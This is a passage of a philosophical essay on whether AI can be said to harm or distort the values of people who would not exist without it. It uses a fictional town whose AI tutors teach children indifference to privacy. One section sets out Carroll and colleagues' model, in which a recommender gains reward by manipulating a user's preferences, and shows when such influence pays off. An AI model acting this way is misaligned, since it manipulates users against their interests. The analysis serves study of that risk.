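The philosopher Ramon Das also compares two lives that begin with the same birth, but his comparison doesn't require anyone to have failed in a duty afterwards. He suggests that when we say colonialism harmed someone alive today, we can mean that she would have been better off growing up in another place, even though we seem to mean that she would have been better off if colonialism had never occurred.

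One of Das's examples is Phillipe, who grows up in Haiti, a country Das supposes French colonialism has harmed. Phillipe would probably never have existed without colonialism, but a French family could have adopted him at birth, and then he would very likely have been richer. Das argued similarly about benefits in an earlier paper on climate change. Esther, a citizen of a rich country, has benefited from industrialisation in the sense that she is better off than if she had grown up from birth in a poor, undeveloped country.

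Das gives three conditions for using this method in cases of historic injustice:

1. It is fairly easy to imagine the person growing up in a group that differs greatly from her own in morally relevant ways.
2. Growing up there would make a morally relevant difference to her life.
3. It is plausible that the historic event harmed or benefited the groups in question.

He thinks that Haiti meets all three and that slavery in the United States probably doesn't meet the second. He writes that it is far from obvious that an African American child would be better off with a white family in a mostly white neighbourhood.

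In 2030, Mira's case might meet the conditions. Suppose Hollin, a town near Arden, has banned AI from its schools. A couple there could have adopted Mira at birth, and their local school would have taught her to guard her records. The third condition is the hardest to meet. Hollin may have banned AI because its people already cared more about privacy than people in Arden did. In that case Mira would have been better off in Hollin, but AI would not be the reason. Das's example has the same weakness, since France and Haiti differ in many ways besides their roles in colonialism.

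Suppose that by 2050 every town uses AI. Das requires only that we can imagine the child growing up in a different kind of group, and we can imagine a town without AI even if none exists. However, his claim about Phillipe is statistical, and it is convincing because we can look up the incomes of real families in France. If nobody lives without AI, we have to guess how children in an AI-free town would turn out. Some isolated religious communities may still live without it, but they would differ from Arden in so many other ways that we would learn little about AI by comparing them. And no family in the Arden of Tomas's childhood could adopt a baby born in 2050.

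We could still compare towns that use a lot of AI with towns that use less, or towns that use different tutors. Those comparisons could support a complaint that Arden used too much AI, or the wrong kind, but we could not learn from them whether a child born in 2050 would be better off without any AI. Even Hollin in 2030 is not a full example of life without AI, because the adults there may use it at work and the town belongs to an economy that AI has already changed.

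### Removing one system and removing them all

Mira's complaints about particular tutors and companies have held up better than her complaint about AI as a whole. This is odd, because AI seems to be made up of particular systems. Tomlin (2022) explains in *The Impure Non-Identity Problem* how every act in a set can make someone worse off even though the whole set makes nobody worse off.

In one of his examples, a commander orders 2,000 soldiers to lay one landmine each. Many years later, each mine will injure a child. If the soldiers lay 1,000 mines or more, families leave the area and have different children than they would have had if they had stayed. All 2,000 soldiers obey. The injured children would not have existed without the commander's order, so on the comparative account his order harms none of them. But if any one soldier had refused, the other 1,999 mines would still have driven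 the families away. The same children would have been born and one of them would have escaped injury, so each soldier harms a child.

A case with just two AI systems can work the same way. Mira exists because the recommendation system introduced her parents, and the tutor later teaches her to be careless with her records. Idris exists because his parents met while working for the company that makes the tutor. When he grows up, the recommendation system persuades him to give away his records.

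| What we remove | Mira | Idris |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Exists, loses her records | Exists, loses his records |
| The tutor | Exists, keeps her records | Never exists |
| The recommendation system | Never exists | Exists, keeps his records |
| Both | Never exists | Never exists |

The tutor harms Mira and the recommendation system harms Idris, but the two together harm neither of them. "This AI system harmed someone" can be true of every system in Arden, while "AI harmed someone" is false of all of them together. (In reality Tomas and other common people would still be there for AI to harm.)

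The table assumes that removing the tutor leaves Mira's conception unchanged. This assumption is safe if the company withdraws the tutor after she is conceived, but not if it never made the tutor. Tomlin thinks that an individual act of war has comparatively few effects on who exists. I find it hard to believe that this holds over several decades, given MacAskill and Mogensen's argument that everyday acts change who is born. If they are right, complaints about a single system are mostly limited to what it did after the person was conceived, unless we also accept Roberts's test.

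How we should judge such cases depends on whether harming someone is worse than causing an equal loss that leaves nobody worse off than they would have been. Parfit held that it is not. Tomlin supposes, for the sake of argument, that a harm is twice as hard to justify as such a loss. On that assumption, defending the country might justify the commander in giving the order but not any soldier in obeying it.

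He also imagines that the commander could lay all the mines by pressing a button. Since this would be a single act, it would harm none of the 2,000 children, so the commander would have a reason to prefer the button even if it injured one extra child. If Arden's tutor and recommendation system belonged to one company that launched both with a single command, the launch would harm neither Mira nor Idris, whereas two separate companies would harm them both. It is hard to believe that whether they are harmed could depend on who owns the software. Tomlin thinks cases like this might push us towards Parfit's view, although some philosophers he has talked to are unmoved.

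For those who still think harm is worse, Tomlin suggests considering how closely the acts are connected. Soldiers follow orders, and some plans achieve nothing unless everyone takes part, so it makes sense to judge those acts as a set. AI companies mostly act independently, and each product has to be worthwhile on its own. By his reasoning, we should usually judge the companies' acts one at a time and count what happened to Mira as a harm. A government that merely allowed the companies to operate would have to count it as a harm too. As Tomlin recognises, this reverses the usual view that we are less responsible for harms that other people freely choose to do.

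Competition creates a further difficulty. Suppose that every AI tutor sold in 2034 plays down privacy. If Mira's tutor had not existed, her school would have bought another one and she would have learned the same lessons, so no single company made her worse off. If several people stab Caesar and any one of the wounds would have killed him, we can say that they killed him together. Mira can't say that all of Arden's AI systems together harmed her, because one of them introduced her parents and without it she would not exist.

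Tomlin discusses similar cases involving carbon emissions, and his answer depends on the order of events. If it was already settled who would exist before the damage became unavoidable, those people can complain about a smaller set of acts. Mira existed by 2030, and the tutors started teaching her in 2034, so she can say that the tutors together harmed her, because without them she would still have existed and would have kept her records. But if by 2028 Arden had lost every teacher and parent who might have taught her to value privacy, the damage was already unavoidable before she was conceived, and she cannot make this complaint.

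By the same reasoning, we can compare Mira's life with how it would have gone if Arden had given up AI the day after her conception. This comes fairly close to a comparison with the no-AI world. It covers everything AI did to her directly and doesn't require a town without AI to exist anywhere, but it leaves out whatever AI had already done to the adults who brought her up.

### Which complaints survive

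Each reply lets Mira keep some complaint, though often a narrower one than "AI harmed me":

| Reply | What she can say | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Meyer | AI left me badly off | Does not help if her life is going well |
| Harman and Shiffrin | AI caused me distress | Hard to tell a surgeon from an attacker |
| Woodward | I had a right to a better upbringing | May condemn parents who had no better option |
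| Parfit | Arden has gone worse than it would have | She has no grievance of her own |
| Roberts | Someone could have given me a better tutor | Almost everyone who influenced her life harmed her |
| Boxill and Sher | The company failed to put things right after I was born | Needs an earlier wrong, and blames the failure to repair it |
| Das | I would have been better off growing up in Hollin | Needs a similar town without AI |
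| Tomlin | The tutors harmed me | Does not cover AI's effects before her conception |

The complaints about what happened after Mira's conception are the strongest, because they are compatible with the comparative account of harm. They also include most of the objections a critic of AI tutors would want to raise. A complaint that AI became widespread depends on Roberts's test or on one of the accounts that reject the comparison, and those have more serious drawbacks.

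All of this assumes that Mira's indifference to privacy was bad for her in some way. If she had never needed insurance and had been content all her life, she would have no grounds to claim harm under most of these replies, though a critic might still think something had gone wrong with her values.

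## Whether calling a person's values distorted requires an undistorted version of her

Suppose nobody misuses Mira's health records, and she lives contentedly to 90. A critic who still says that AI distorted her values could mean two things. On the comparative meaning, her values differ from those she would have had without AI. On the process meaning, she acquired them in an objectionable way, for instance because someone deceived her or bypassed her judgement.

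Whether a person's values have been distorted is a separate question from whether they differ from the values she would otherwise have had. If someone bribes a jury to acquit, the verdict is corrupt even if honest jurors would have acquitted too. Similarly, if a chatbot made Tomas lose interest in privacy by lying to him about his records, it changed his mind in an objectionable way even if he would have lost interest with age anyway. If he had instead moved to a village where nobody locks their doors, his values might have changed a great deal without anyone distorting them.

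The non-identity problem threatens only the comparative meaning, because how Mira came by her values depends on what actually happened. We still need a comparison to show that her tutor's lessons caused her indifference to privacy, since she might have picked it up from her parents. But that comparison is between her actual life and how it would have gone from 2036 onwards without the lessons, and Mira exists in both.

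### Judging values by how they arose

The philosopher John Christman worked out a detailed version of the process meaning. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, starts from the fact that nobody chooses her values from nothing, and asks when the values we find ourselves with are our own. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his three conditions for being autonomous with respect to a desire. In plainer words, they are:

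1. The person did not resist the development of the desire when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention.
2. Her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection.
3. Her reflection was at least minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

Mele noticed that the third condition covers only her reflection on how the desire developed. Christman told Mele in correspondence that he also wanted to require minimal rationality in the present.

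Christman's later essay *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* replaces the resistance test for autonomy with one based on alienation. Someone lacks autonomy with respect to a trait if, on learning how she came by it, she would want to reject it and would feel it as an outside force. Christman's example is a woman who discovers that she is devoted to revolutionary activities only because kidnappers once tortured her, a memory she had suppressed. If the discovery would make her disavow her devotion, she is not autonomous in that respect. The test concerns her attitude to the trait rather than to its history, since someone can think her parents were too strict and still accept how she turned out.

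Suppose a journalist shows Mira, at 25, emails revealing that the company behind her tutor added the privacy lessons so that pupils would hand over their data more readily as adults. If she would then want to be rid of her indifference, that indifference fails Christman's test. She may never see such emails, so the test involves a hypothetical, but the hypothetical is about how the actual Mira would respond to them. We don't need to know anything about a Mira who grew up without AI.

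In a series of posts that includes *Premise one*, Nora Ammann (2023) applies a similar idea to AI. She argues that human values are malleable and that some changes in them are legitimate while others are not. For her, legitimacy depends on how a change comes about, whatever the new values are. She describes three people who all come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it. Finley watches a stream of jazz videos chosen by a recommender system and becomes obsessed within weeks.

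All three end up with the same value, so jazz can't explain why Elsa's case is worse than Daniel's. Ammann thinks the difference is that Daniel directed the change himself and could have slowed or stopped it, while the cult's methods took most of that control away from Elsa. She finds Finley's case ambiguous because nobody coerced Finley, but the recommender serves a company's commercial aims and may encourage compulsive watching.

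Suppose Elsa leaves the cult, recovers, learns exactly what it did to her and finds that she still loves jazz. On Christman's later account, her love of jazz may now be her own, but on Ammann's it still came about illegitimately. We can reach either verdict without knowing whether she would have liked jazz if she had never met the cult.

### Where the standard comes from

One objection is that the process meaning of "distorted" still requires a standard for judging which processes are objectionable. The critic may be taking that standard from the no-AI world without saying so, by treating an upbringing without AI as normal.

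Someone who calls a person's values distorted may be comparing her with an undistorted version of herself, but he doesn't have to. A driving examiner needs a standard of good driving, but he doesn't need to know how the learner would have driven with a different teacher. The rule that teachers should not lie to pupils applied to human teachers when Tomas was at school and applies to AI tutors in 2036.

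It is harder to say where such rules come from. Christman tries to leave as much as possible to the person herself. He argues that for any process said to destroy autonomy, he can imagine someone who autonomously wants her choices formed that way. But he can't leave everything to her because, as he also points out, manipulators could shape a whole life coherently, and severe enough conditioning could make people identify with their desires even after they learn where those desires came from. If Mira's tutor also taught her that only paranoid people care about the origin of their opinions, the company's emails would not bother her.

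Christman deals with this by excluding reflection under distorting influences, such as drugs, intimidation and an education that severely limits a person's opportunities to raise questions and reach "minimally independent conclusions". But how severe is too severe, and how much independence is enough, depends on what a decent education is like, and we can't settle that from Mira's own reactions.

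Some philosophers apply a standard to the values themselves. A review of *The Politics of Persons*, a later book by Christman, gives the example of a military code of honour that demands unconditional obedience to superiors. On views Christman calls perfectionist, someone committed to this code may lack autonomy even if she affirms it after long critical reflection. This approach doesn't need an alternative version of Mira either. But indifference to privacy is not much like unconditional obedience, and some people were indifferent to privacy long before AI.

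Mira's age raises a further difficulty. Tomas and Elsa already had values and judgement that someone could bypass, but Mira was four when she started with her tutor and had no opinion about privacy. Ammann calls her account provisional and says she wants to test it on parenting and education. Those cases will probably be difficult for it, because four-year-olds don't direct their own schooling and can't stop it. If self-direction were the whole standard, nearly all early education would fail it, including what Tomas's teachers did.

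However, some objections to a process don't depend on the child's having earlier values. If the tutor tells Mira that companies delete health records after a year, and the company knows this is false, the company has deceived her whether or not she had a view about records. We can also judge early teaching by what it leaves a child able to do later. Parents who raise a daughter in their religion and make sure she can question it at sixteen do something very different from parents who make sure she can't. And even young children have some relevant wishes. Mira might already have been hiding a diary from her parents at six, when the lessons began. If so, the lessons worked against a wish for privacy she already had.

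The process meaning does not cover everything a critic might object to. Suppose the tutor never lies and welcomes every question, but privacy doesn't come up because hardly anyone in Arden thinks about it any more. Mira grows up indifferent to it. Nobody has deceived or pressured her, and she can change her mind whenever she likes. Tomas may be dismayed, but nothing was wrong with the process that formed her values. A critic who still calls them distorted has to object to indifference itself, go back to the comparative meaning, or admit that his complaint is about Arden.

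### Heyd's challenge

Heyd (2009) argues in *The Intractability of the Nonidentity Problem* that the problem also arises for comparisons that begin after a person's conception, when they concern how that person grew up. Such comparisons have so far seemed to avoid the problem in Mira's case because she exists in both scenarios. Heyd's view about rights left Mira free to complain about how the tutor treated her, but this further argument would take away much of that complaint.

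Heyd distinguishes numerical identity from biographical identity. Numerical identity is a matter of being one and the same individual, whatever one's traits, and it is settled at conception or soon after. Biographical identity is the kind of person someone becomes through upbringing, culture and choice, and it takes years to form. Applied to Mira, his argument goes like this:

1. With a different upbringing, Mira would have been the same individual but would have had a different biographical identity.
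2. She judges what is good for her partly by the values that belong to her biographical identity.
3. So with a different upbringing she would have judged what is good for her by different values.
4. So there is no standpoint of her own from which that other life would have been better or worse for her.

Heyd says it would make no sense for him to criticise his parents for bringing him up as a secular Israeli Jew instead of an English Anglican priest, even if the priest's life would have been easier or more successful by some impersonal measure. He extends the argument to choices people make as adults. A philosophy professor can't coherently regret not going into politics, because his career helped form the preferences he would use to compare the two. It is also unclear whether Paul should assess his conversion on the road to Damascus by his old Jewish values or his new Christian ones.

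His hardest example concerns Jewish children whom Christian families hid during the Holocaust and whose parents did not survive. The usual principle, to do what is best for the child, supports both returning such a child to a Jewish community after the war and letting her stay. If we think only of the individual, staying would be easier for her, because she has settled into a Christian life and may not remember any other. But remaining Jewish is in her interest if we think of the Jewish child she was when she arrived.

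If Mira had had a different tutor from the age of four, she might have become a guarded, sceptical woman. That woman would have found the actual Mira's openness unbearable, and the actual Mira would find that woman's life just as unbearable. If Heyd is right, we can't use either reaction to judge which life is better for Mira.

The argument depends on how much the upbringing changed. Heyd accepts that biographical identity is a matter of degree, and his typical examples of what determines it are culture, religion and moral character. One set of lessons about health records hardly gave Mira a new biographical identity. The two lives could also share some standards. Mira would not want to pay more for insurance in either life, so she could still complain about an expensive policy. Heyd allows something similar for Paul, who could say that his later life suited him better if his underlying character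 had stayed the same. Heyd's argument is therefore strongest when the tutor shaped Mira's whole outlook and she has lost nothing she cares about.

This is also where Heyd's argument has its worst consequence, which is that the more thoroughly someone is indoctrinated, the less ground she has for complaint. Imagine a sect that brings up a girl to believe that her only worth lies in obeying its leader. She obeys, and judges her life by how well she obeys. By Heyd's argument, a free upbringing would not have been better for her. If the indoctrination had half failed, she would have kept some standards by which her life was going badly, and so would have had some ground for complaint.

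Heyd distinguishes his cases from adaptive preferences, Jon Elster's term for desires that people reshape because they can't satisfy the ones they had. He regards these as a response to frustration within an existing identity, whereas a conversion can be an authentic choice of a new identity. The girl in the sect fits neither description, because she neither gave up an earlier desire nor chose anything. Heyd could still condemn the sect's leaders for their character, as he condemns parents who knowingly conceive a seriously ill child when they could have had a healthy one by waiting. But then the girl has no complaint, although she seems to be the person they mistreated.

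Heyd reports, and accepts, a point by David DeGrazia that weakens the parallel with Parfit's problem. Biographical identity presupposes numerical identity, because an individual must exist before she can have a biography. In the no-AI world there is no Mira whose life could go better. With a different tutor there is a particular girl, already born, with two possible biographies, so the question "better for whom?" has an answer. DeGrazia's point doesn't supply a neutral standard for ranking the two biographies, but it shows that Heyd's argument lacks such a standard, whereas in Parfit's cases a person is missing.

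Heyd uses such a standard in a note on injuries before birth. Jeff McMahan had doubted that someone injured in the womb has a complaint if he has adapted to his condition and prefers his life as it is. Heyd answers that he has a complaint if he could have had better opportunities, even if he has adapted. If that is right about injuries in the womb, it seems right about the classroom too, especially as Heyd also says that events before birth may form part of a biographical identity. By the standard of opportunities, the girl in the sect has a very strong complaint, and Mira has a much weaker one, since she can start guarding her records whenever she wants.

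David Velleman agrees that the same individual could have had another life, but he rejects the comparison for a different reason. In *Persons in Prospect*, he argues that we are connected with our past and future selves because we can pass thoughts to them through memory and anticipation. Nobody can do this with the person she would have been. Velleman thinks he might have become a freelance writer if he had not gone back to graduate school in 1978. He can envy that writer, but he thinks it is confused to regret not having the writer's life. He concludes that nothing done before a person's birth can harm her, even if she would have existed anyway.

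His view still leaves room for some complaints. If a thief empties Velleman's bank account, he can resent the theft on behalf of his past self, who lost the prospect of a comfortable future. In the same way, Mira could say that the lessons took possible futures away from the six-year-old with the diary. She would not have to claim the life of any other Mira as her own. (Velleman thinks such resentment should fade as the past self recedes, so she would have less to resent at 60 than at 20.)

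### Why Mira's approval settles little

Mira might tell the critic that she likes her values and is glad she had her tutor, but she would probably say this whether or not he was right.

R. Jay Wallace argues that when we are deeply attached to someone or something, we are committed to affirming the conditions that made it possible, even objectionable ones. Mira loves her life, so she can hardly wish that AI had never become widespread. But this follows from her attachment, and is little evidence about whether the spread of AI was good. She also need not approve of the lessons, since she would have existed without them. If they led her to a job where she met her husband, though, she may affirm them too, for reasons that have nothing to do with privacy.

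Elizabeth Harman's *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009) examines how much such gladness can justify. It starts with a harmless-looking inference: if I stay in and work on my paper, I'll be glad I did, so I should stay in. Harman then considers the parents of a deaf baby who could have a cochlear implant. They know that without it their son will probably become a happy deaf adult. Deafness will have shaped his character and friendships, and they will love him as he is and be glad they left him deaf. This seems to imply that they should refuse the implant. But they can also expect to be glad if they accept it, so the same reasoning recommends both choices and must be flawed somewhere.

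Harman sets aside gladness that is unreasonable or rests on misleading evidence, such as the contentment of someone who takes a drug that makes her happy with terrible decisions. The parents' gladness would be different, because they would understand their situation and it is reasonable to love a child as he is. So we can't dismiss Mira's gladness just by saying she must be confused, but it may still not show that she had the better upbringing. If she had grown up in Hollin, the town that banned AI from its schools, she would probably be glad of that instead. *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (Harman 2015) discusses a related worry, that parents' testimony about whether parenthood is worthwhile may be unreliable because they are glad their children exist.

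Mira's approval would be stronger evidence if it were less predictable. If most people who grew up in Arden were glad of their schooling and most people from Hollin regretted theirs, that would be some evidence in Arden's favour. Her approval would also be stronger evidence after she had read the company's emails, as Christman's test requires. If she instead came to resent the indifference her tutor had taught her, that would be even stronger evidence for the critic, because the lessons made that reaction less likely.

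### Letting earlier or later preferences judge

The model by Carroll and colleagues makes the difficulty precise by letting a person's reward function depend on her state of mind. The same act by an AI system can then score differently when her state of mind changes. In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. The first exposure scores −100 by his original preferences but turns him into a believer, and each later exposure scores +100 by his new preferences.

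We can use the same scores for Tomas. Each year an AI feed either shows him material that plays down privacy or leaves him alone. Leaving him alone scores 0 by any of his preferences. After a year of the material he stops caring about privacy. If the feed shows it to him for $n$ years, the totals are:

$$\text{judged by his preferences at the start: } -100n$$

$$\text{judged by his preferences at the time: } -100 + 100(n-1) = 100(n-2)$$

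$$\text{judged by his preferences at the end: } 100n$$

After three years the totals are −300, +100 and +300. The feed has done the same thing in each case, and only the preferences we use to judge it differ. A system optimized to please Tomas at each moment therefore does better by changing him if he remains a user for at least three years. A system optimized for his approval at the end does better by changing him even if he stays for only one year.

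Unlike Tomas, Mira has no view about privacy at the start, so her first year of lessons scores 0. The table gives both their totals after three years, assuming that without AI Tomas would have kept caring about privacy.

| Preferences used to judge | Tomas | Mira |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | −300 | 0 |
| At the time | +100 | +200 |
| At the end | +300 | +300 |
| In the no-AI world | −300 | No score, because she does not exist there |

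Two of the four standards count against what the feed did to Tomas, but none counts against what the tutor did to Mira. The last row has no score because of the non-identity problem, while the first row has a 0 only because of Mira's age. If we judge teaching only by the preferences a person actually has at some time in her life, any lessons that work will come out well, as long as they start early enough.

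Richard Pettigrew's proposal doesn't change this. In a blog post, *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he explains that he came to think of himself as a group of selves with different values when he was deciding whether to adopt a child. If we give Tomas's earlier self a weight of $w$ and his later self a weight of $1-w$, the total is $-300w + 300(1-w)$. This is positive whenever $w$ is less than a half, so the verdict depends on that weight. For Mira the total is $300(1-w)$, which is never negative, whatever the weights.

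Giving all the weight to earlier preferences isn't a good general rule either. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which a young man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate it if he became one. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he was.

Carroll and colleagues also propose a more cautious rule, which permits influence only if it does at least as well as inaction by every set of preferences the person could come to have. This rule could protect Mira. A tutor could have taught her to care about privacy, and the actual lessons score badly by the preferences she would then have had. She would still exist with those preferences, so the rule does not depend on the no-AI world. But they warn that the rule may permit only inaction, and it is unclear what inaction would be for a child. If the tutor stays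 silent about privacy, Mira will learn some attitude to it from her parents or friends.

The scores also omit how a person was influenced. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can look desirable if we keep the mathematics of Bob's case and change the story. The same numbers could describe a man who dreads opera, goes once because a friend asks him to, and loves it for the rest of his life. To tell his case apart from Bob's, we would have to know whether the friend was honest with him and whether he was free to leave at the interval.

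## Whether a society whose members have been replaced can have had its values distorted

A critic who finds nothing wrong with Mira's upbringing may still object to what has happened to Arden. The town existed long before AI and would still exist without it, so he can try to compare Arden as it is with Arden as it would have been. But a town has no mind, so he first has to explain what he means by its values.

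### What a town's values are

He might mean how values are distributed among the residents. For example, perhaps 30% of Arden's adults object to sharing health records in 2050, while 60% would have objected in the no-AI world. He might instead mean the values built into the town's laws and institutions, such as a bylaw that requires the clinic to ask patients before sharing their records. Or he might mean the values of whoever holds certain offices, such as mayor.

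A town's laws and leaders may not reflect its residents' values. A bylaw from 2015 may still protect records when hardly anyone cares about them, and a mayor who cares deeply about privacy can be elected for her plans for the roads. Laws and residents' values also depend differently on who the residents are. Every birth and death slightly changes the spread of values among residents, but a bylaw can be the same in both worlds even if the two populations have nobody in common.

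Nickel (2025), in *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change*, argues that writers on the subject often assume a simple picture, in which most people in a society give up one set of values and adopt another. They might say, for example, that a society which valued chastity came to value sexual freedom after the arrival of the contraceptive pill. Nickel thinks values change in more ways than this, and builds on a list that the philosopher Nicholas Rescher published in 1967. With examples from Arden, the list looks like this:

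- **Acquisition and abandonment:** people start to value something new, such as a right to have old posts deleted, or stop valuing something altogether.
- **Redistribution:** more or fewer people hold a value that some already held.
- **Rescaling:** people still value privacy but now put convenience above it.
- **Redeployment:** they extend privacy to new things, such as conversations with a chatbot.
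- **Restandardization:** they used to call a record private if only a doctor had read it, and now call it private if only the insurer's software has.

The fall from 60% to 30% is a redistribution of existing values. Some people in Arden were already indifferent to privacy in 1970, and a larger share of people are indifferent in 2050 than would have been without AI. A redistribution can still be harmful. If the share of people who enjoy cruelty rose from 1% to 50%, the town would have gained no new value, but it would be a much worse place.

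A person can adopt a value that is new to them even if others in their town have long held it. Nickel calls a change "emergent" when people adopt values that don't displace any they already had, often because they are young and the setting is new. He imagines Jones, a teenager in California in the 1990s, who discovers the internet and joins an online culture that prizes open access. Jones gave up no earlier value to do so, and neither did Mira when she became indifferent to privacy. Nickel expects this kind of change to cause little conflict at first, because nobody feels they have lost an old value. People start arguing later, when those like Mira have to agree on rules with those like Tomas.

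He also describes "differential" change, in which groups within a society move in different directions. Social media can do this if it drives apart people whose values at first differed only moderately.

Nickel's categories explain how technology shapes what individuals value, so they leave out the membership effect, in which AI changes who lives in Arden but not what anyone thinks. Population data can partly separate such replacements from changes of mind. Whether either counts as distortion is a separate question that his model isn't designed to answer.

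### Whether Arden would be the same town

A football club that had signed different players would still have been the same club. The same seems true of towns. Everyone who lived in Arden in 1900 has died, but nobody thinks Arden is now a different town.

Herstein says that whether a group today is the same as one from a hundred years ago depends on resemblance, causal links, memory, and whether members and outsiders regard it as one group. People can't make themselves the heirs of any group they admire, but the stories they tell about their past help determine whether they continue an earlier group. Once a nation or a religion is established, he says, most of the events that determine who belongs to it do not determine whether it exists.

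This concerns one group at two times, whereas the critic compares Arden in two possible worlds. But the two worlds were identical until AI became widespread, so until then they contained the same Arden. In each world, the later town is connected to that earlier Arden through its families, buildings, records and memories. If a town can survive the gradual replacement of all its residents, it should not matter that the replacements are different people in each world.

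Heyd (2024), in *Group (Non) Identity and Historical Justice*, is generally sceptical of attempts to avoid the non-identity problem by talking about groups, but he accepts this conclusion about whole societies. He separates the question of whether a group would have existed without the harmful event from the question of whether it would have been better off. The second makes sense only if the answer to the first is yes. He thinks American society would have existed without slavery, because slavery changed its character but not so much that it became a numerically different society. If slavery did not have that effect on American society, tutors and recommendation systems are unlikely to have had it on Arden.

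### Groups that AI created

Heyd's first objection is about groups that owe their existence to the event they complain of. His main example is African Americans. Without slavery, this community would not have existed, so on his view slavery can't have made it worse off than it would otherwise have been.

AI systems can create groups too. Suppose a recommendation system starts showing four hundred people who have trouble sleeping one another's posts. They begin to meet online every night, call themselves the Lanterns, and tell each other everything, including what is in their medical records. The Lanterns would not exist in a world without AI, so a critic can't say that AI made the group more careless with its secrets than it would otherwise have been.

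He can still say it about each member, because they were all adults in 2028 and would have existed anyway. The Lanterns are the reverse of Arden in the distant future, when the town exists in both worlds but its residents exist in only one.

| Group | Does the group exist in the no-AI world? | Do its members? |
|---|---|---|
| Arden in 2026 | Yes | Nearly all |
| Arden in 2150 | Yes | Few or none |
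| The Lanterns in 2028 | No | Yes |
| The Lanterns in 2150, if their descendants keep the group going | No | Few or none |

Only the last row leaves the critic with almost nothing to compare.

Even there he may have a narrower complaint. Herstein concedes that a wrong can't harm the group it creates, but he gives two replies. Slavery lasted for centuries, so much of it happened to a community that already existed. And the failure to repair the harm to the first members became, in time, a harm to the group. The first reply applies easily to the Lanterns. If the company changes its system in 2031 so that members who reveal the most get the most attention, it acts on an existing group, so we can ask what that group would have been like if the company had left the system alone.

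### Residents who prefer the town as it is

Many groups existed before they were wronged. Heyd's second objection is that, after a long time, such a group's narrative identity may have changed, that is, its members' understanding of what the group is and what belonging to it means. Its present members are attached to the group as it is now, not as it was when it was wronged. This objection parallels his argument about the biographical identity of individuals.

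By 2100, children in Arden might learn at school that theirs is the open town, where neighbours have nothing to hide, and find their great-grandparents' worries about health records quaint. They would feel no loss and would not want the old Arden back. Heyd points out that the Jewish people have kept their identity for millennia, yet contemporary Jews do not see the expulsion from their land in the first and second centuries as calling for compensation.

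His objection works better against compensation than against a claim of distortion. Compensation has to go to someone who has suffered a loss, and it is hard to find such a person among the contented residents of 2100. But a critic can say that Arden's values were distorted without asking anyone to pay. The residents' attachment to the town as it is doesn't refute the critic either, because they would probably have been just as attached to the other Arden if they had grown up there. Mira's gladness about her schooling settled little for the same reason.

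Truccone (2024), in *Responding to historical injustices*, denies that claims like these depend on the group's identity. He discusses the claims of indigenous people in Argentina over the Conquest of the Desert, a nineteenth-century military campaign against them. In his view, the claimants need not belong to numerically the same entity as the victims. It is enough that the group that suffered the injustice has survived.

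The difference between surviving and remaining identical is clearest when groups merge. If Arden and Hollin become one town in 2060, the new town can't be identical with both, since they were different towns. But it would be odd if the merger cancelled everything owed to Arden. *States' culpability through time* makes a related argument about wrongdoers. It holds that a state can be culpable for what an earlier state did if it descends from that state in the right way, even across secessions, unions and the founding of new states. Its example is Australia's culpability for Britain's invasion of the continent.

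Truccone also thinks people can't be selective about their inheritance. If they present themselves as the continuation of a group that left them good things, they can't consistently deny the connection when the same group also left them bad ones. He uses this argument to explain why the successors of wrongdoers have reasons to make amends, but it also applies to Arden's residents in 2100. If they are proud of the library the town opened in 1905, they can't treat the Arden whose people guarded their secrets as a different town. They can say that the town used to be wrong about privacy, but then they disagree with the critic about the value of privacy, not about the town's identity.

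### The mayor, whoever that is

The values of an office's holders are easier to compare. Suppose Arden's mayor in 2050 is Ines, who sells the residents' health records. In the no-AI world the mayor would have been Paul, who would have kept the records private. "The mayor cares less about privacy than the mayor would have without AI" is true on the *de dicto* reading, where "the mayor" means whoever holds the office. It may be false on the *de re* reading, where it means that Ines cares less about privacy than she herself would have without AI, because she may have held the same views since school.

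In *Voices from another world*, Caspar Hare (2007) argues that what happens to people *de dicto* can matter morally. In one of his examples, Tess is a safety officer who makes drivers wear seat belts, and a year later the injuries from car accidents are less severe. Accidents depend on split-second timing, and fastening a belt takes a few seconds, so most of the people who had accidents that year would not have had one if Tess had banned belts instead. In that sense, she made things worse for those particular people. But she did her job, which was to make things better for accident victims, whoever they turned out to be.

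David Boonin replies that this job could mean two things, as Räsänen (2023) reports in *Defending the de dicto approach to the non-identity problem*. Tess might have to ensure that whoever has an accident suffers less harm from it, or that whoever has an accident ends up in better health. If the second were her job, she could do it by steering accidents towards healthier people, which is absurd. Boonin adds the case of a new doctor with twice as many applicants as places. If her duty were to have patients who are as healthy as possible, whoever they are, she should turn away the sick applicants.

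The same ambiguity affects the complaint about the mayor. The critic might mean that AI made whoever is mayor care less about privacy. Or he might mean only that the mayor ends up caring less. If AI simply helped Ines to defeat Paul, only the weaker claim is true. A doctor who accepts only healthy patients has not cured anyone, and software that helps an indifferent candidate to win has not distorted her values. (If it won her the election by deceiving voters, the critic has a good complaint, but it is about the election.)

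Räsänen defends Hare with a case in which the final level of health seems to matter more than the size of the loss. A water inspector has to send contaminated water to one of two districts, or it will reach both. In the rich district, the health of those who fall ill would drop from 100 to 90. In the poor district, it would drop from 80 to 75. Räsänen thinks the inspector should send the water to the rich district because the victims would then end up at 90 instead of 75, even though each of them would lose more.

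Many people would agree with him about the water, but the example gives little support to comparisons between different people, because everyone in both districts exists whatever the inspector does. We can explain her choice by saying that people in poor health have a stronger claim to protection, without comparing one set of victims with another. He answers Boonin's example of the doctor by distinguishing protecting people from harm, as the inspector does, from benefiting them, as the doctor does. It is hard to say whether protection or benefit is at stake when Ines becomes mayor in place of Paul.

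Heyd rejects "whoever it is" claims for another reason. Richard Vernon had argued that a duty not to expose others to lethal danger protects anyone led into that danger. Heyd agrees but says this duty gives no claim for compensation to a particular person who was born only because of the danger. Likewise, Arden's voters may regret that their mayor cares less about privacy than whoever would have been mayor without AI, but that doesn't give Ines grounds to complain that AI made her careless.

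### Pairing people across two worlds

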